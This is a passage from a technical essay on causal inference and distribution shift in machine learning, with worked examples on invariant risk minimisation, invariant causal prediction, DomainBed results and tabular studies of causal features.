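| Covariance of X and Y | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Mean of Y when X happens to be 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of Y after do(X = 2) | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows determine a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so both models have the same one and could not be distinguished even with an infinite sample. But setting X to 2 raises the average of Y to 2 in model A, while in model B it replaces the equation for X and leaves Y unchanged.

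In both models, the best prediction of Y from X is X itself, with an average squared error of 1. After do(X = 2), the error of this rule is still 1 in model A but rises to 6 in model B. Testing on data from the original distribution would not reveal this increase.

If X and Y may share a hidden common cause, the effect of setting X is even harder to determine from the observed data. Let Z be an unrecorded variable with variance 1, let X := Z, and let Y := bX + (1 − b)Z + V, with V as in model A. Since X equals Z, the observed data are the same for every value of b. After do(X = 2), the mean of Y is 2b, which can be any number.

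The same ambiguity arises when the inputs shift without anyone setting X deliberately. Suppose the variance of the inputs rises from 1 to 2.5 at a new site. In model A, only the spread of X has changed, and the best prediction is still X. In model B, W could have become noisier, its variance rising from ½ to 2. The best prediction is then 0.4X, and the average squared error of the old rule rises from 1 to 2.5. The training data and the new unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases. Like the two worlds of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, this example shows that some assumption is unavoidable, but it also suggests that the assumption could be about how the data are generated.

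Real data can be just as ambiguous. In early 2020, a smaller share of confirmed Covid-19 cases ended in death in Italy than in China within every age group, but Italy's overall share was higher because its patients were older. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that the right comparison cannot be determined from the numbers alone. If a country affects the ages of the people who become ill there, the age difference is part of the country's total effect, and the overall figures are the right ones. In a well-known comparison of kidney stone treatments with the same reversal, stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so the right comparison was between patients with stones of similar size.

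### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021). The three levels of Pearl's hierarchy are seeing (observations), doing (interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals). By the theorem, for almost every structural causal model there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. Even knowing the results of every intervention almost never settles all counterfactual questions. The exceptions to both claims have measure zero in the space of possible models.

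Answering a question at one level therefore requires information from that level or a higher one, which can take the form of an assumption. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Outside machine learning, the statisticians Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also write in *Causal Inference* that the field needs assumptions beyond those for analysing associations.

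The theorem shows that observations alone cannot justify an answer about interventions. It does not imply that a model trained on observations will fail under every shift. The model may give the right answer because its design or training favours the right explanation, just as someone who guesses model A may be right.

### Finding the direction

The most direct way to choose between models A and B is an experiment. If someone sets X to 2 ten times, the average of Y will be close to 2 in model A and close to 0 in model B, so ten trials would usually be enough to tell which model is right. Background knowledge can also help, such as knowing that later events do not cause earlier ones or that illness does not change a person's age.

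Data from a second environment can help distinguish the two models without an experiment. Suppose the variance of X rises to 2.5. If labelled examples show that the best prediction of Y is still X, the data fit model A, and if it becomes 0.4X, they fit model B. This inference assumes that only one equation has changed, because model A could also produce the second result if the equations for X and Y both changed in just the right way.

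With three or more variables, observations alone can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler on a random timer each make a lawn wet. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated overall, but they are related on days when the lawn is wet, because if it hasn't rained, the sprinkler must have run. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern indicates that rain and the sprinkler cause the wet lawn, and not the reverse. Other patterns are ambiguous. For example, a chain of causes from X through Y to Z produces the same statistical pattern as a chain from Z through Y to X.

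The method also assumes that effects do not cancel out. If a drug raised blood pressure directly and lowered it by the same amount through another route, the drug and blood pressure would appear unrelated. The method is also difficult to use with many variables, because even ten allow more than four quintillion causal diagrams without loops.

Finally, one can restrict the form of the equations by assuming that the effect is always some function of the cause plus independent noise. For example, suppose X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus independent noise with the same distribution. When Y is 0.1, X must lie between 0 and 0.1, but when Y is 1, X can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about X depends on Y, so X cannot be written as a function of Y plus independent noise. Under the assumption, one can therefore infer the direction from the data. The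 main exception is straight-line relations with Gaussian noise, which include models A and B. Schölkopf and colleagues report that several methods based on such ideas detect the direction better than chance, but methods that do so can still make many mistakes.

The claim that i.i.d. data contain no causal information is therefore too strong, since they can contain some under the right assumptions. The obstacle to inferring causes from ordinary training data is that we don't know how the values arose, not that the data are i.i.d. Suppose an experimenter sets X for each case by drawing a random number with variance 1, and model A then produces Y. The data are i.i.d. and have the same distribution as before, but anyone who knows how the experimenter set X can rule out both model B and a hidden common cause.

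### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf's own assumption concerns how the parts of a causal model relate to one another. His example uses the altitude A and average annual temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal factorisation of the joint distribution is P(A)P(T|A), although P(T)P(A|T) is equally correct mathematically.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each station is either high or low and either cold or mild. In Austria 20% of stations are high, and in Switzerland 50% are. In both countries, 90% of high stations and 10% of low ones are cold.

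| | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| High stations | 20% | 50% |
| High stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Cold stations | 26% | 50% |
| Cold stations that are high | 69% | 90% |

Only one row differs between the countries under the causal split (the first two rows), but both differ under the other split (the last two). A model that predicts temperature from altitude would work in either country, while one that predicts altitude from temperature would need correcting, as the medical test did when the prevalence changed.

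Schölkopf uses the term "mechanism" for the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. His principle of independent causal mechanisms states that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Moving every weather station uphill would change the distribution of altitudes, P(A), but not how altitude affects temperature, and knowing where a country put its stations reveals nothing about atmospheric physics. The variables themselves can still be dependent, and altitude and temperature are strongly correlated.

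The stability of P(T|A) also depends on what the model omits. This model omits latitude, which also affects temperature. Norway is much further north than Austria, so a Norwegian station will usually be colder than an Austrian one at the same altitude, even though the physics is the same. Schölkopf and colleagues claim only that the relation is close to invariant between Austria and Switzerland.

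### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle. They propose that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms. If the distribution is factored without regard to causes, a change in one mechanism can alter many or all of the factors. For example, when a robot's finger knocks over a cube, two objects change position but a great many pixels change value. A change in lighting may alter every pixel.

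If the hypothesis holds, adapting to a new environment should need few examples. A joint distribution over ten yes-or-no variables can require 1,023 numbers. If each variable has at most two direct causes, its mechanism requires at most four probabilities, and the whole model at most forty. If one mechanism shifts, the learner has to relearn at most four numbers.

The hypothesis also suggests an explanation for the cows and camels. The process that gives a cow its shape is the same everywhere, but where cows graze differs from region to region. A classifier that modelled these two processes separately could update its model of backgrounds and keep what it had learned about shape.

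Schölkopf supports this modular approach with an experiment by Parascandolo and colleagues, who distorted images of handwritten characters by shifting them, adding noise or inverting the contrast. Several small networks competed to undo the distortions, and the one that did best on an image was trained further on it. Each network specialised in one distortion, and the learned corrections also worked on Sanskrit characters. But the experimenters had built the data from separate mechanisms, so the result shows that a network can find such mechanisms when they exist, not that natural data contain them.

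The hypothesis is hard to refute because nobody has specified how small a "small" change must be. If a shift altered every mechanism, a defender could call it a large one.

### A prediction about unlabelled data

The principle leads to one prediction about semi-supervised learning that researchers can check against existing results. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that whether the unlabelled inputs help depends on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs.

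In causal prediction, the input X is a cause of the label Y. Let θ describe P(X) and φ describe P(Y|X). If neither mechanism carries information about the other, a learner's initial beliefs about them are independent, and seeing unlabelled inputs x₁ to xₙ changes those beliefs to

$$p(\theta,\varphi\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;p(\varphi)\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta).$$

The distribution of the inputs depends only on θ, so seeing inputs alone doesn't change the learner's beliefs about φ. For example, suppose a thermostat turns on the heating below a set temperature. A learner given ten thousand temperature readings, but no record of when the heating was on, learns nothing about that setting.

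In anticausal prediction, Y is the cause and X the effect. Reading handwriting is an example, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The independent mechanisms are now P(Y) and P(X|Y), and the inputs depend on both:

$$P(X)=\sum_y P(Y=y)\,P(X\mid Y=y).$$

Suppose the level of a substance in the blood is around 3 in healthy people and around 7 in people with a disease. Unlabelled measurements from ten thousand people will form two clusters with a gap near 5. One labelled person from each cluster is then almost enough to train a good classifier. Many semi-supervised learning methods assume that inputs in the same cluster have the same label, or that the boundary between labels runs through a region with few inputs. Both assumptions connect P(X) with P(Y|X), as one would expect in an anticausal problem.

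Contrary to the prediction, unlabelled data can help with a causal problem when the model is too simple to be right about every input. The data show which inputs are common, and training the model to be most accurate on those can reduce its average error, even though the data reveal nothing about P(Y|X).

### Testing the prediction

Schölkopf presented the prediction in a 2011 lecture, before his team checked it. For the 2012 paper, they reviewed results from three earlier studies of semi-supervised learning and ran no new experiments. According to Schölkopf, the review supported the prediction. Because the prediction came first, this is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards. However, the review covered only three studies, and the researchers who made the prediction also sorted the problems into causal and anticausal.

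The sorting is difficult because identical data can arise in different ways. Schölkopf and colleagues describe three ways to get labelled images of digits. If an experimenter tells someone which digits to write, the label causes the image. If someone labels finished images, the image causes the label. If writers choose their own digits and record them as they go, the choice causes both the image and the label.

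Jin, von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) carried out a much larger review of research on language in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*. They class summarising and grammatical tagging as causal, because a person reads the text and then produces the summary or tags. They class judging the sentiment of a review as anticausal, because the writer's opinion produces the text. Answering questions can be either, depending on how the data were collected. For the SQuAD dataset, people saw a passage containing the answer and then made up a question, whereas in Natural Questions, the questions came first, as search queries.

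Jin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 published results on semi-supervised learning and 30 on domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model to a new distribution. The principle predicts that adaptation should be easier in the causal direction, where P(Y|X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. They found both sets of results consistent with the predictions. They also cite studies of machine translation in which the benefit of unlabelled text depended on which language a sentence was originally written in. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) restates the conclusion and recommends recording the causal direction of new datasets, but it relies on the same review and adds no independent test.

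The success of modern language models is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Jin and colleagues class summarising and tagging as causal tasks, so by the simple version of the argument, pretraining on unlabelled text should hardly have helped with them, yet it has greatly improved both. One plausible reply is that web text includes many articles together with their summaries, so it is not purely unlabelled. Another is that people who write summaries share a language and habits of thought with people who write articles, so P(X) may carry a lot of information about P(Y|X). If the second reply is right, the argument's logic still holds but its premise fails for language, so it can't be used to predict which language tasks will benefit from pretraining.

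### Objections

Schölkopf's examples start with variables such as altitude, which people have already named and measured. A photograph consists of pixels, and the pixel in the top left corner causes nothing that matters in other photographs. Schölkopf and colleagues treat an image as an unknown function of hidden causal variables, such as the positions of objects, and call the search for these variables causal representation learning. I.i.d. images are not enough to identify these variables, since infinitely many sets of hidden variables can produce the same distribution. Schölkopf also admits that suitable high-level variables are "probably the exception rather than the rule".

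Schölkopf suggests that acting on the world might reveal the causal variables. When a person picks up an object, all of it moves, so a program that controls part of a scene could group together the pixels that move together. This is plausible for solid objects but less so for the variables that matter in economics or medicine, such as confidence or frailty.

Another objection is that the world may not divide into separate mechanisms. People choose thermostat settings with the local climate in mind, so temperature readings may carry information about the setting. Jin and colleagues describe a teacher who adjusts questions to what the pupils know, which makes the process that produces the questions depend on the one that produces the answers. They add that some mechanisms may have evolved together. Such dependence is probably common wherever people or organisms adapt to one another, and the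 principle is most convincing for physical processes such as the cooling of air with altitude. Independence is a weaker assumption than i.i.d., as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, because it requires mostly the same mechanisms instead of the same distribution, but it can still be false.

A third objection is that training data may already contain interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues ask why one couldn't train a huge model on data that cover many interventions. They reply that nobody can check in advance whether the data are varied enough, and that if the data aren't, the error under an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. They accept that bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often beat out-of-distribution benchmarks in the short term, but say that causal assumptions have the advantage of being explicit.

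Their reply is correct about guarantees, but it doesn't show that such a model would fail in practice. A collection of web pages may be an i.i.d. sample of web pages, yet many of the pages report what happened when somebody changed something, as in drug trials, repairs and failed recipes. The causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent a model from learning about interventions from such reports, because they contain information from the second level. An agent trained by reinforcement learning observes the effects of its own actions directly. Whether language models acquire causal knowledge in these ways is an empirical question that the theorem cannot answer.

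### Chollet's diagnosis and Schölkopf's

Chollet and Schölkopf agree that a high score on i.i.d. test data is poor evidence of wider generalisation. To explain why, Chollet looks at how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, and he favours models that resemble programs, whereas Schölkopf looks at what information the data contain about the process that produced them.

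The difference is easiest to see in problems that fit only one of the diagnoses. No learner, however efficient, can tell model A from model B using the shared data. A preference for short programs doesn't help, because both models take two lines to write down. The learner needs an experiment, a second environment or prior knowledge. Likewise, a more efficient learner given the same photographs of cows and camels would only discover sooner that the background is the better clue.

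Sorting lists is the opposite case, in which Chollet's diagnosis explains the failure and Schölkopf's adds little. A network that has learned to sort five numbers but fails on ten isn't missing causal information, because the numbers in a list completely determine their correct order. The training examples don't specify what to do with longer lists, but the simplest program that sorts five numbers by repeated comparison also sorts ten.

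Chollet's and Schölkopf's arguments both apply to throwing a ball on the moon. Chollet says people can succeed after very few attempts because they have an abstract model. In Schölkopf's terms, gravity has changed but the laws that turn speed, angle and gravity into distance have not, so one throw is enough to update the model. Chollet does not put it this way, and his argument about the rocket is not a theory of causal inference. But the formula is useful on the moon both because it is a short program and because it separates what changed from what stayed the same.

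Schölkopf and Janzing define the independence of mechanisms using the length of the shortest program, as Chollet does for generalisation difficulty. Two mechanisms are independent if knowing the shortest description of one does not help shorten the description of the other. Like Chollet's formula, this definition does not provide a direct test.

Their remedies differ more. Chollet recommends program synthesis, while Schölkopf recommends training on data from several environments, learning from interventions, and building models from parts that engineers can replace separately. ARC-AGI-3 rewards some of both approaches, because each key press is an intervention that can reveal a rule, and the scoring favours efficient players. Astra's success there shows that a system built on a language model can learn the rules of a small game by acting in it, but leaves open whether earlier models failed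 because they learned inefficiently or because they never had the chance to act.

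## Whether methods that seek invariant features work

Schölkopf recommends training on data from several environments, because a second environment can distinguish between causal models that fit the first equally well. Researchers have built on this idea with methods for finding an invariant predictor, a rule whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. The idea is mathematically sound, but in the largest comparisons these methods have done no better than ordinary training.

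Methods that seek invariant features need information that ordinary training discards. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys this evidence, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled digits from different writers in the same way.

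### A cause and a symptom

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example in which one input is a cause of Y and the other is an effect of it. To make it concrete, let X₁ be a worker's exposure to a toxin, Y the damage to the worker's liver, and X₂ a blood test that measures the damage:

$$Y=X_1+N,\qquad X_2=Y+M.$$

N and M are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. N has variance s, which may differ between factories, and M has variance 1.

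X₁ misses Y by N, and X₂ misses it by M. The best prediction from both inputs gives more weight to the one with less noise:

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{s+1}\,X_1+\frac{s}{s+1}\,X_2.$$

At s = 9 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and at s = 1 they are both 0.5. The best prediction from exposure alone is X₁ itself, whatever s is, so its coefficient of 1 is invariant.

However, the invariant rule is much less accurate. At s = 9 its average squared error is 9, compared with 0.9 for the rule that uses both inputs. It becomes the better rule only if the blood test gets much worse. Suppose a new hospital uses a cheaper test whose noise has variance v. The old two-input rule then misses Y by 0.1N − 0.9M, so its average squared error is 0.09 + 0.81v.

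| Variance of the test's noise | Error of the two-input rule | Error of exposure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.9 | 9 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 81 | 9 |

If nothing changes, the exposure rule, which ignores the test, has ten times the error of the two-input rule. It is more accurate only if the variance of the test's noise rises more than elevenfold. But its error stays at 9 however noisy the test becomes, while the error of the two-input rule grows without limit. Relying only on the invariant input therefore reduces accuracy under a mild shift and improves it under a severe one.

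### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use data from several environments to find the causes of a variable Y. They assume that some set of inputs predicts Y by the same linear rule and with the same error distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set if the environments do not differ in anything else that acts on Y.

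Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests every subset of the inputs, including the empty one. It rejects a subset if no single linear rule based on it fits all the environments with the same distribution of errors. It reports only the inputs that appear in every remaining subset. The true set of causes very probably passes the test, so any input that appears in every remaining subset is very probably a cause.

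For example, suppose s is 9 in two factories. The variance of exposure is 1 in the first and 16 in the second, and the variance of the blood test's noise is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The table gives the error variance of the best rule in each factory.

| Inputs used | First factory | Second factory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | Rejected |
| Exposure | 9 | 9 | Kept |
| Blood test | 0.9 | 3.4 | Rejected |
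| Both | 0.9 | 2.8 | Rejected |

Only exposure survives, so ICP reports it as a cause. If the factories differed only in their blood tests, the empty set would survive too, because Y would have variance 10 in both factories. The empty set shares no variables with any other set, so ICP would report no causes. It would also report none if the two environments were identical, which is the right result when the data are not enough to identify the causes.

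Peters and colleagues also give examples from experiments that disabled yeast genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set failed the test. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passed.

ICP suits data of this kind, with named variables, but not photographs. A subset of pixels has no causal meaning, and even 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues add that ICP would fail in their own example. If s differs between factories, the errors of the exposure rule have different variances, and ICP rejects even the true cause.

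### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to deal with both problems. A network learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor w turns the features into an answer. IRM looks for the lowest total risk, on condition that the same w is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

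Here R^e is the risk in environment e. A representation that keeps only exposure meets the condition, because the best coefficient is 1 in every factory, but one that keeps both inputs does not, because the best weights change with s.

Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for every environment at each step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

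$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

In this version Φ gives the answer itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient measures whether scaling the answers slightly up or down would reduce the risk in environment e. The penalty is zero only if no such scaling would help in any environment. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

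Suppose s is 10 in one factory and 20 in another, and exposure (X₁) also has variance s in each. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives exposure a weight of 1/16 and the blood test 15/16. This rule is penalised because its predictions would be more accurate if they were 1.5% smaller in the first factory and 0.8% larger in the second. The only linear rules with no penalty are to predict X₁ and to always predict 0, which is less accurate.

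IRM selects the exposure rule over the pooled rule only if λ exceeds about 41. The exposure rule has a total error of 30 over the two factories, while the pooled rule has a total error of about 1.9 and a small penalty. People who use IRM have to choose λ themselves, and the choice matters a great deal.

### The number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM often fails even with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, every example has invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the predictor that IRM scores highest relies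 partly on environmental features.

This happens because unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose grass and fences both suggest a cow, with strengths of 3 and 1 in one country and 1 and 3 in another. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both countries, so it passes IRM's test. The sum would fail if the data included a third country with strengths of 2 and 1, because its strength there is 3, and no other combination is equally strong in all three countries.

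Photographs probably contain thousands of environmental features, while the standard datasets have only a few environments each. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved their own guarantee, but according to Rosenfeld and colleagues' summary, it requires roughly d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation. For MNIST's 784 pixels and a rank of 10, that is about 850 environments.

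For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores environmental features on nearly all the training data but uses them on inputs from sufficiently different environments. Its IRM penalty is almost zero. If the correlation between the environmental features and the label reverses in a new environment, the predictor can be wrong almost every time. The proof shows that IRM's objective does not exclude such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that IRM would avoid this failure if the training environments covered nearly all the possible ones, but that ordinary training should then work just as well. CLIP improved on sketches in a similar way, by training on data that contained them.

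### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared IRM and seven other methods designed for distribution shift with ordinary training. Both had co-written the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out, giving every method the same network architectures and the same number of attempts at choosing its settings. Including repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks.

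Ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best special method 67.2% when settings were chosen on held-out data from the training environments. On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best results that earlier papers had reported for their own methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain these results, and that other methods might benefit from them too.

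The choice of settings mattered most on Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made to show the benefit of IRM. Each digit is shown in one of two colours. The correlation between colour and label varies in strength across environments, and in one environment it is reversed. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based only on shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

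| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM came close to the 75% limit only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using the test environment, which a real user could not do. Users normally choose settings by accuracy on data from the training environments, and the factory example illustrates why this can fail. On data from the training factories, the pooled rule has a squared error of about 0.9, while the exposure rule, which is the invariant one, has a squared error of 10 or more. Anyone who picks the more accurate rule on that data will reject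 the invariant rule, even if IRM has found it.

Defenders of invariant methods have therefore proposed other ways to select models. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports better results from selecting them by a test of conditional independence than by accuracy. It also claims the highest accuracy in the worst environment, which is a fairer measure of an invariant method than average accuracy.

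Model selection cannot be the whole explanation, though. Even with settings chosen on the test environment, IRM averaged 69.0% over the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

Another defence is that those six datasets are the wrong test. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, argues that the six datasets do not deliberately link any misleading feature to the label. A network trained only on photographs may do badly on cartoons simply because cartoons look different, even if it did not rely on a misleading feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already asked why anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs.

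This defence is reasonable, but it greatly narrows the claim for invariant methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested such methods on medical data with added misleading correlations of varying strength. The methods beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than ordinary training did on data without the misleading correlation.

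### Causal features in tables of data

These image tests don't show whether the causal idea is wrong or the methods fail to find causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by using published research to decide which features cause the outcome, instead of relying on a method to find them. They studied 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health, income and voting, each with data from several groups or settings.

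In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are racial groups and there are 25 features. Nastl and Hardt labelled four of them causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also includes features such as obesity and diet, which may both affect diabetes and be affected by it. Another six, including high blood pressure, are anticausal, meaning that diabetes causes them.

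They trained 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the environments they were trained on and in new ones. Models with only the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in new environments than the models with every feature. They lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

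In all five tasks with anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. IRM and similar methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied ICP to six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

They also checked whether errors in their labels could explain the result, by moving single features between groups and testing 500 random sets of features for each task. The only notable exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. There, removing the feature that records the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

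The study is strong evidence against using only causal features for data like these. It is a weaker test of the theory that using only causal features gives the lowest worst-case error under arbitrarily large changes to the inputs, provided the data include every direct cause. Nastl and Hardt accept this but question how often those conditions hold. They also cite a finding that smaller classes helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California, so even a causal relation may not carry over to a new place.

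### Unstable causes and stable symptoms

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which causal features had done worst. They found that many features labelled causal had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many non-causal ones were almost perfectly stable. Race, for example, was an unstable causal feature in the income data. They suggest that Nastl and Hardt had mislabelled some features or that the data lacked other causes of the outcome.

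This explains the results well, but it does not make the causal approach easier to use. Someone building a model would have to choose features before seeing the new environment, working from the same published research and with the same gaps in the data. Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal feature predicted better after the non-causal ones reversed their relation to the outcome, but this result follows from how they built the data. Their equation even uses the "non-causal" features to produce the outcome, which is an odd way to model a false clue.

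*When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference paper by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, attributes the success of non-causal features to hidden common causes that differ between environments. Suppose unrecorded local wealth affects both people's schooling and their income. Rent may affect neither, but it is correlated with local wealth. A model that predicts income from rent as well as schooling can therefore adjust for differences in wealth between towns, which a model that uses only schooling cannot do.

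One of their comparisons uses Nastl and Hardt's three groups of features. In new environments, a standard tree-based model scored 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. IRM scored between 61% and 65%. These results fit their explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that more features carry more information.

### Whether data can identify causal variables

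With images, researchers must first find the causal variables, a task called causal representation learning. Theorists ask whether these variables are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them, apart from trivial choices such as their order and units.

A small case shows how a second environment can help. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent hidden Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let two sensors each record a different linear mixture of them. The variables

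$$\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{Z_1-Z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent with variance 1, so they explain the recordings equally well. No i.i.d. sample can show which pair is the real one. If the variance of Z₁ rises to 4 in a second environment, Z₁ and Z₂ are still independent, but the other pair now has a covariance of 1.5. Only the real pair is unrelated in both environments.

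If a third hidden variable also stayed the same, a method could still confuse Z₂ and the third variable with mixtures of the two. The variables have to change in different ways for the data to separate them all, so the number of environments matters here too.

The example also assumes that the mixture is linear and that the hidden variables are independent. Neither is true of photographs, where the position of a lamp affects the brightness of every object in a complicated way. Proofs for non-linear mixtures generally need stronger assumptions, such as a separate intervention on each hidden variable. An experimenter with a robot arm might be able to make these interventions, but there is no guarantee that a collection of web images includes them.

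### A few labelled examples from the new environment

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training so often outperforms these methods on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and even a correct invariant rule may predict poorly in the environment where people use it. Labelling a few cases from that environment reduces both problems.

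One of their examples is predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. A rule based on the causes of the disease is invariant. Some symptoms look different on different skin, so they are unsafe to use, but another symptom may or may not have changed. The developer can train one rule with the doubtful symptom and one without it on the plentiful old data, then use the new cases only to choose between them.

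For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how different the candidates must be for this to work. With n labelled cases from the new environment and k candidates, the best candidate's risk must be lower than the others' by at least about

$$\frac{\log k}{n}.$$

With two candidates and 100 cases, this is about 0.007, ignoring constant factors. The usual analysis of picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases requires a gap of order 1/√n, or 0.1 here, so they use a more careful procedure. They also prove that no procedure can reliably exploit a much smaller gap, even with unlimited old data.

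When the gap is large enough, choosing among good candidates can take far fewer labelled cases than learning a rule from the new environment alone. Learning a rule with 20 inputs to within 0.01 of the lowest possible risk takes on the order of 2,000 labelled cases, while choosing among good candidates takes on the order of 20 in favourable conditions. The old data must be plentiful, and the inputs must not have shifted too far.

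Large causal shifts tend to produce large gaps, so this use of causal knowledge helps most where ordinary training is most likely to fail. In the blood test example, the two rules have errors of 81 and 9 once the test's noise reaches a variance of 100, and ten labelled patients would nearly always be enough to identify the better rule. If the noise had not changed, the same ten patients would show that the blood test was still worth using. Kostin and colleagues prove their results only for linear models with named inputs, and do not yet show how to get the same benefit from a large network trained on images or text.

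## Whether a system trained to predict can acquire a causal model

Methods that search for causal features have not beaten ordinary training, but ordinary training on varied data might produce causal knowledge without anyone designing for it. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, yet it can explain why a bridge collapsed or suggest how to fix a boiler.

A model can draw on different abilities to answer causal questions well. It can recite that smoking causes lung cancer because the claim appears in many of its training texts. To infer causal structure, it would have to work out causal relations from new data, such as measurements of three unfamiliar chemicals. To act well, it would have to predict the effects of its own interventions, such as pressing keys in a game it has never seen. A model that recites medical facts perfectly may still fail at the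 other two tasks.

### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This holds regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility. A classifier fits this description, with the predicted label as its decision and the negative loss as its utility. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy.

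The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are setting it to a value, adding a constant, or swapping yes and no. The shifts also include mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random with known probabilities.

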